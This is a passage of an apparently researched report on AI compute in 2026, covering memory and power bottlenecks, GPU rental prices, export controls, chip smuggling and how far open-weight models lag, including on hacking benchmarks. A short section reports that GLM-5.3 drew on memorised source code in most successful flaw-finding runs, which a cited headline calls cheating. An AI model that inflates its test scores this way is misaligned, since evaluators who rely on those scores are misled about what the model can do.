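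It's unlikely to happen again, though. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in the total should slow towards that rate. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and the next one, to Vera Rubin, is only about 2.2× per chip on the index.

The total could grow more slowly over the next year even if annual sales keep rising. If the total was 1 in mid-2025 and 4.6 in mid-2026, that year's sales added 3.6. If the next year's sales add 3.3 times as much, the total would reach 16.5, or 3.6 times its mid-2026 level. If sales of agent capacity grew only 2.5-fold, the total would roughly triple.

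### Memory, packaging and processors

Besides HBM, an AI chip needs a processor, which the industry calls logic, and a factory has to join the two in a single package.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three had effectively sold out by May 2026 and that the shortage is unlikely to end before 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. HBM's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025. The four largest chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

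Epoch AI estimated that these four companies took over 90% of the world's HBM supply by value in 2025. Their share jumped at the start of the year, partly because new US export controls cut off Chinese buyers. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. The larger share let the four designers expand faster than the memory industry. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, a little less than double. The four designers' spending on components rose 2.4-fold over the same period.

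They can't do this again, because there is hardly any supply left to take from others. Their output can now grow only about as fast as HBM production, unless they put less memory beside each processor. That would keep the count of H100-equivalents rising but leave less memory on each one for running agents. China won't make up the shortfall soon either. Somala expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

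Packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the processors for leading AI chips, packages most of these chips by mounting the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Its capacity for this grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025, and the shortage eased. Epoch AI first estimated the four designers' share of the 2025 capacity at over 90%, and later, once the expansion was under way, at 80–85%, which still leaves little to spare.

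Logic has been easier to get. The four designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. If Nvidia needs more wafers, it can outbid a phone maker. Getting more wafers should become harder as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of the output. New factories also need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. And production can't respond quickly to a jump in demand, since TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

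### Power and money

AI chips also need electricity. According to the AI Index, AI data centres had about 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity by late 2025, with 11.8 gigawatts for the chips themselves and the rest for cooling, networking and other equipment. Leading chips do about 40% more calculation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips. If total calculation grows 2.6-fold a year, power capacity must therefore nearly double every year (2.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.9).

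*State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from the investor-run Air Street Press, argues that the main constraint has already moved from chips to power, land, permits and debt. That seems inconsistent with memory makers having sold everything they can produce, but a shortage of power could well leave delivered chips unused in warehouses. Such a shortage would limit the number of agents less than the number of chips, because new chips can run many more agents on the same electricity. On AgentPerf, a megawatt of GB300s supported 61,400 agents, compared with 2,600 for a megawatt of H200s, so an owner with no spare power could run many more agents by replacing old chips.

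Money may be the main limit on the growth of AI computing after 2026. The hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Total capital spending on AI was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Two more years of 70% annual growth would bring that share close to 3%.

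So far the hyperscalers have paid for most of this out of their profits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 projection that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. This was an extrapolation made before the quarter began, so it doesn't show that spending has overtaken cash flow. Construction wouldn't stop if it did, but the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building.

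Outside lenders have begun to pay for chips. Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and it closed the first $35 billion in June 2026, for one gigawatt (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*). At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. Growth that relies on loans of this size could end abruptly if AI companies earned less revenue than the lenders expected.

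Even then, the stock of computing would keep growing for some time. If spending had stayed at its mid-2026 level while chips kept improving by 49% a year, the total computing power sold to date would still have roughly doubled over the following twelve months.

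## Who can get this computing, at what price and under what rules?

Anyone with a payment card can rent a powerful GPU by the hour, and in late 2026 an H100 costs roughly $3. Owning such hardware is much harder. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a memory shortage has more than tripled the price of the best graphics card for home computers. US law limits who may buy or rent advanced chips, but the limits depend on where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it wants, and they hardly affect small renters.

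### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI tracks how many chips Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have acquired. It estimates that the five companies' combined share of the world total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total.

The other owners' share fell from 37% to 29%, but the amount they own has grown a lot. Even if the whole decline had happened in 2025, when the world total roughly tripled, they would have ended the year with more than twice what they had at the start (3 × 29 / 37 ≈ 2.4). By the end of that year they held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. These owners include specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese internet firms and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and most aren't individuals.

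Ownership is also a poor guide to use, because so much of the hardware is for rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five best-supplied AI developers:

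| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million chips. That is 38% of the chips in operation if new chips take one quarter to start running, and 51% if they take two. The share is probably under half, but the margin is thin. The remaining AI computing serves smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems unrelated to agents, such as those that choose advertisements and videos.

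The leading developers' share may well grow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than everyone else. On those assumptions, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

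The same company can both rent out computing and rent it from others. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Musk's company, and part of a larger data centre nearby. By December, Musk was publicly asking other companies to rent him GB300s, provided the machines were already running (IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*).

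### The price of a GPU-hour

Renting GPUs got cheaper in 2025. Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June, and by the end of the year smaller cloud companies were asking between $1.49 and $2.99 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs. Amazon and Google charged $3 to $4.

Prices then began to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40%, as demand soared for Claude Code and for open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5. In May, Epoch AI put the year's increase in GPU-hour prices at about 30% and considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. According to the price tracker Silicon Data, an H100 cost just under $2 an hour to rent in January and close to $3 by August (*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026)).

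By October, H100 rental prices differed widely depending on who measured them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of completed deals at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. The $2.74 figure is the best guide to what customers pay, since many don't pay the advertised rate. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

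Estimates of the increase since January vary even more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites increases of 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, based on figures from the data firm Ornn. But Silicon Data's figures show the B200 rising only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August, so a doubling can't have been typical of all B200 rentals. The increase for old chips is less in doubt. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January, though one would expect it to be losing value.

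Over a longer period, old chips have become cheaper relative to new ones. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) covers 75 providers. In it, the median advertised price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise came from more powerful models joining the newest group.

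SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly drop it had seen for many contracts. Another tracker, Liquid Compute, put the B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October (Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026)). Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, while large blocks with fast connections were getting much more expensive. If he is right, small customers are getting some relief while the big laboratories face rising prices.

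A more expensive GPU can cost less per agent because it has room for more of them. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and has room for 7 agents running the 32-billion-parameter example model with 32,768 tokens of context each, or 39 cents an hour per agent. A B300 rents for $7.19 an hour and has room for 31, or 23 cents each. A customer who keeps the chip full therefore pays about 40% less per agent on the newer B300. Someone who needs only one agent doesn't get this saving, and would pay nearly $2,000 a month for an H100 to themselves.

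### Why home computers got dearer

A gaming graphics card is the obvious choice for people who want to run agents on their own hardware. The best of these is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and launched at $1,999 in January 2025. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that it now sells for $4,920 above that price, or about $6,900 in total. Two other reports give similar prices. UNIAN's *Техноблогер назвав найвигідніші та найбільш переоцінені відеокарти 2026 року* (2026) gives a December price of $6,899, and TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* (2026) gives a markup of 236%, which works out at about $6,700.

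A buyer could instead spend $6,899 to rent an H100, which has two and a half times the memory, for 105 days without a break. Renting is usually cheaper for anyone who won't use the GPU day and night.

UNIAN's figures, which come from the YouTube channel Tech YES City, also show which cards have risen most:

| Nvidia card | Memory | Launch price | December 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $470 | 24% |
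| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | over $750 | over 75% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,469 | 96% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | about $2,100 | 112% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $6,899 | 245% |

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti have the same processor, so the difference in price between them comes almost entirely from memory. The extra 8 GB added $50 at launch and adds about $280 now. The increase hurts anyone who wants to run agents at home, because an agent with a long context needs more than the 8 GB a gamer can manage with.

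Prices rose fastest in the autumn. The RTX 5090 cost at least $5,000 around the start of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months. Top-end prices now show signs of falling. The cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost €7,176 on 30 November, down from close to €8,900 for the same card at some point in the previous two weeks (Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026)). But TecnoAndroid reports that average graphics card prices across ten countries still rose 6% in November.

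Demand for HBM reduces the supply of other memory. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, and DRAM is also the main memory of ordinary computers. Graphics cards use another variety, GDDR. The same three manufacturers make most of the world's supply of all these types from the same silicon wafers, so a wafer used for HBM can't be used for PC memory. HBM sells for roughly 30% more than ordinary DRAM, and the manufacturers have shifted production towards it. A Samsung executive expected HBM to take up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. AI data centres also buy a lot of ordinary memory for their servers, and their total share of the world's DRAM in 2026 may be about 70%. JP Morgan expected DRAM prices to end the year at five times their 2024 level. Laptops and game consoles have also become more expensive, and PC sales have fallen.

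The shortage may also be keeping useful products off the market. According to a leak from distributors, Nvidia planned to release a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 in January 2027 but has put it on hold (Centrum.cz's *Nvidia zrušila vylepšenou RTX 5080 s 24 GB paměti* (2026)). Nvidia never announced the card. It needed 3 GB memory chips, which cost about three times as much as 2 GB chips. Nvidia uses the larger chips in its professional cards, whose buyers can pay more.

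Memory makers expect the shortage to get worse. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, and the company's chairman thought production would stay 20% below demand until at least 2030. These companies gain from such forecasts, since customers who fear a shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. But customers have already committed to much of the 2027 supply. Samsung has sold almost 80% of its memory output for that year, by one investment firm's estimate, and Micron has reportedly sold 75% of its HBM.

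Supply will probably stay tight in 2027, but the years after that are much harder to predict. Analysts at the financial company BNK, cited by UNIAN, expect memory prices to drop sharply as early as mid-2027. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity later. Memory factories take years to build, and if several open just as spending on AI slows, home hardware could suddenly become cheap again.

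### Export controls and customer checks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the restrictions, extended them to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to another country. The US government has also loosened some restrictions. In December 2025, it said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

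For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent them abroad. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown hard drives full of data to Malaysia to train models on Nvidia chips there. Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia, partly to serve such customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of the world's largest chip importers.

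The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computing. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other countries. If the data centre starts serving such a customer later, the operator needs a licence as well. Separately, chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is American and the supplier reports the transaction. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

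The threshold for "a large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. That equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). This limit is low for training a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips, but high for running agents. At 7 agents per chip, a Chinese company could rent enough H100s to run more than 5,000 copies of the example model without anyone needing a licence under this part of the rule.

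The rule is in force but could still change, because it is an "interim final" rule and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, and it had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such services (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). BIS now says the 2023 rule already banned such rentals, which surprised many lawyers.

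The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced. The repeal also removes a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Cloud companies outside the United States now have a reason to check who their customers are, because suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong, directly or indirectly, to owners in the restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). The check covers ownership and doesn't require anyone to ask what the customer will run, so a criminal in an unrestricted country would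 pass it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, but the Biden administration left office a year later without making it final.

These checks also don't establish where a chip is, but timing its replies to a trusted server could. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed to require some form of location check on exported chips. Timing can expose a chip that has moved to another continent, but only if nobody has extracted the key, and a smuggler can avoid the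 check by keeping the chip offline.

Governments have so far relied more on monitoring and disclosure. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

### How many chips get through anyway

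Smugglers buy servers legally in one country and divert them across the border. The best quantitative evidence for the Malaysian route comes from customs records. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling on that scale. The shipments would plausibly appear only in China's records because importing them broke American law rather than Chinese law, so smugglers had more reason to hide them when they left Malaysia than when they arrived in China.

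The comparison can't prove that the missing servers held restricted chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods or recording shipments through a third country. But a sixfold difference is large, and court cases also suggest smuggling. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, alleging that they had diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. They allegedly used forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, which is a good argument for checks that don't rely on inspectors counting equipment.

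Customs data miss other routes. Epoch AI has also made a broader estimate of smuggling, based largely on indictments and press reports. This estimate is somewhat higher than those of other research groups, though within their margins of error, and excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of records and concluded that its count was almost certainly too low.

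Still, smuggling adds little to the world's supply. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 chips, less than half a percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

The price in China suggests that the controls make chips scarce there. A server with eight B300s costs around $3 million on the Chinese grey market, according to three resellers cited by the South China Morning Post, as reported by Freedom Bunker. The Chinese price has risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 22 million now. Similar servers cost $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to third-party listings cited by the newspaper. Outside China, the November rule may have made chips less scarce. Southeast Asian operators began selling off B300 systems after it appeared, which probably contributed to the fall in rents.

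The controls may affect the spread of agents more through software than through hardware. People all over the world download open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. If these companies can't get enough chips, they will probably release weaker models or release them later, and people who run private agents will have fewer good models to use.

### Could a few owners control who runs agents?

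The case for control starts from the fact that few companies own large amounts of computing. A government that wants to stop someone training a dangerous model needs to watch only a handful of companies, because hardly anyone else has tens of thousands of well-connected chips. The same is true of running agents in very large numbers, since a million copies of the example model, all writing at once, would fill about 32,000 B300s. A customer renting that many chips has a contract, a credit history and an account manager, and the chips' owner can cut it off in minutes.

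Small numbers of agents need little hardware. One B300 can run 31 of them, and the big cloud companies and their many smaller competitors routinely rent out single chips. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open-weight models on rented hardware at 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens, if the customer keeps the hardware fully busy. Modifying a model can also be affordable. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude agents 32 GPUs for 104 hours, and the agents trained a small raw model to the standard of its developer's own finished version. The project cost about $12,000. Its 32 GPUs are far below the threshold of 750 H100s, which in any case applies only to customers from the restricted countries.

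The best open-weight models are harder to run in secret. Kimi K3's 1,400 GB of weights are far too big for any gaming card, but they would fit on a server with eight B300s, which rents for about $58 an hour, or $41,000 a month. A well-funded criminal group could pay that, but it would need an account with a cloud company, which would have its payment details and could switch the server off. Stolen accounts and resellers weaken this check but don't remove it.

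Concentrated ownership therefore gives governments and cloud companies considerable power over training and large fleets of agents, some power over anyone who rents a whole server, and very little over a person using a single GPU. To control what that person runs, cloud companies would have to verify every small customer and monitor their activity, which would intrude considerably on their privacy. Even then, the companies couldn't see a machine in somebody's home.

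## How soon can a capable agent run on modest hardware?

People with little hardware can get access to a new AI ability in two ways. They can buy it by the token from a company that runs the model, once the price is low enough, or they can run an open-weight model that fits on their own machine. The price of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The best open-weight models match closed ones after roughly four months, or six to seven months in hacking, but they need a large server. Models small enough for a gaming card have taken up to a year to match the best models, and may well take longer on long agent tasks.

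### The falling price of a given ability

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date since 2023. The cost is the average price of answering one question, so it depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens a model uses. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes out long reasoning before each answer.

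The cost of achieving the same score fell by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8% of the original (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079), or roughly one-thirteenth.

The most dramatic price drop is on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% in January 2025 for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical. Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), but by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors offer it too.

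The falling price of GPT-4-level performance fits this pattern. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that it cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now (Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). That is a 50-fold drop, or about 3.7-fold a year.

The rate also depends on the subject. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but only 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of the year. The 13-fold average is therefore a poor guide to when a particular ability will become cheap.

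Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell somewhat more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. They used prices from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis and included software engineering, which is closer to what agents do. Even at 5-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $8 in three years.

### How much of the fall comes from chips

Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of answering a question. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If that makes a question 1.49 times cheaper to answer each year, other factors must make it nearly 9 times cheaper (13 / 1.49 ≈ 8.7). On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, chips account for about 16% of the fall.

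Chips account for a larger share of the fall in price if memory is included. The agent capacity sold each quarter grew 3.3-fold in the year to mid-2026. If spending on chips grew by its usual 70% over that year, each dollar bought about 1.9 times as much agent capacity. That would account for about a quarter of a 13-fold fall. But most benchmark questions are short and need little cache, so the lower share is probably more accurate for Roodman's figures. Also, the rent for an H100 rose during 2026 while the price of reaching a given score kept falling.

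The rest comes from better models, better software for running them, and changes in what companies choose to charge. Developers have learned to get the same score from a smaller model, or from one that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. In the comments on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr objected that AI companies lose money and subsidise their users, so part of the fall isn't technical progress. Subsidies could distort any single price, but they can't explain the trend. At 13-fold a year, the price of reaching a given score falls about 2,200-fold in three years, and selling tokens at a tenth of what they cost to produce would account for only a factor of ten.

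People who want to run a model themselves never paid the price premium on a new ability, so they gain nothing when it disappears. They benefit only when the same ability needs less memory or computing, and that probably happens more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### Why agents benefit less

A GPQA question takes one answer, but an agent may go through its loop hundreds of times. In SemiAnalysis's coding sessions, the median request had 88,000 input tokens. Cheaper tokens help, but an agent that makes a mistake halfway through may have to repeat much of its work. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers argued that the price of finished work also includes retries, software to check the result, and a person to approve it, and expected that price to fall much more slowly.

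Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on Artificial Analysis's main index, up from $3.14 for its predecessor, Fable 5. Someone who always wants the best agent won't see a 13-fold saving and may not save anything.

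Higher spending per task doesn't fully explain why agents have become more capable. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, looked at how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling under various cost limits. Strict limits excluded some models, but the doubling time stayed about the same. However, the models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length, which would make agents look more affordable than they are on typical work.

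### How far open-weight models lag in general ability

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. It measured this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about three months.

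The average gap was 8 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. For the lag to be only four months, closed models must have improved unusually fast before May. If they slowed to their normal pace and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag in months would grow even though open models were no further behind in points.

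Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a human expert (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure agrees with Epoch AI's. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year. That seems doubtful, because training on a closed model's output helps developers catch up but not get ahead.

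The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks the lag model by model, using one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. For each open model, he takes the day the weights came out and looks for the first closed model that had already scored as high. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most of the lags were between two and six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring on release day gives each model its shortest lag, which helps explain why Epoch AI's average is longer.

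Performance also varies by kind of work, which a single score doesn't show. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. The analyst firm RedMonk found that Kimi K3 often led benchmarks of long-running agent work but ranked only tenth on the Vals Index, a set of more practical agent tasks (@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*). RedMonk considers the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 the first that were clearly good enough for practical work. It estimates that open models reached that level five to eight months later, between April and July 2026.

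All these lags depend on a few companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Meta, which released the Llama models openly, kept its newer Muse Spark closed. RedMonk found that developers were also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than for safety testing.

### How far they lag in hacking

The lag in hacking is longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The estimate compares their scores on a "Cyber ECI", which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to crash it or take control of it.

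In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. It used 70 narrow tasks and a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into, according to The Decoder. On the narrow tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

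AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

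GLM-5.3 followed in August and largely closed the gap with Mythos Preview on at least one test. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance.

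Writing one exploit is easier than carrying out a whole attack. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on well-known code may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on private software. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily change how far open-weight models lag behind them.

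### Leaving an ability out

Developers can try to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

That is a modest reduction. The previous model scored 33%, and the new one gained 48 points with the filtering, when it would have gained 57.5 without it. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model less useful to everyone else.

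Filtering does have the advantage of being harder to undo than training a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the ability, and users with the weights can often remove the refusals easily. If the model never learned something, they have to find the material and train the model on it themselves. Skilled groups could do that, but it would take them time and computing power, and many less skilled users wouldn't manage it.

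### What fits on which machine

The four-month lag applies to models running on their developers' or a cloud company's hardware. People with less hardware are further behind. In Mozilla's comparison, reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model of any size scored within about three points of the top model. The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40, 23 points below.

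The table gives an example for each of three machine sizes. The memory figures cover the weights alone, except for Inkling-Small, where the figure is the minimum needed to run the model.

| Hardware | Open-weight model | Memory needed | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card, 12 to 32 GB | Qwen3-8B | 4 GB at 4 bits | Ran five simple agents for a simulated year, with gaps in 10% of records |
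| Large workstation or one rented B300 | Inkling-Small | 180 GB | Best open model on one GPU scored 40 |
| Server with eight GPUs, 640 GB or more | GLM-5.2 | 372 GB at 4 bits | Within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on command-line tasks |

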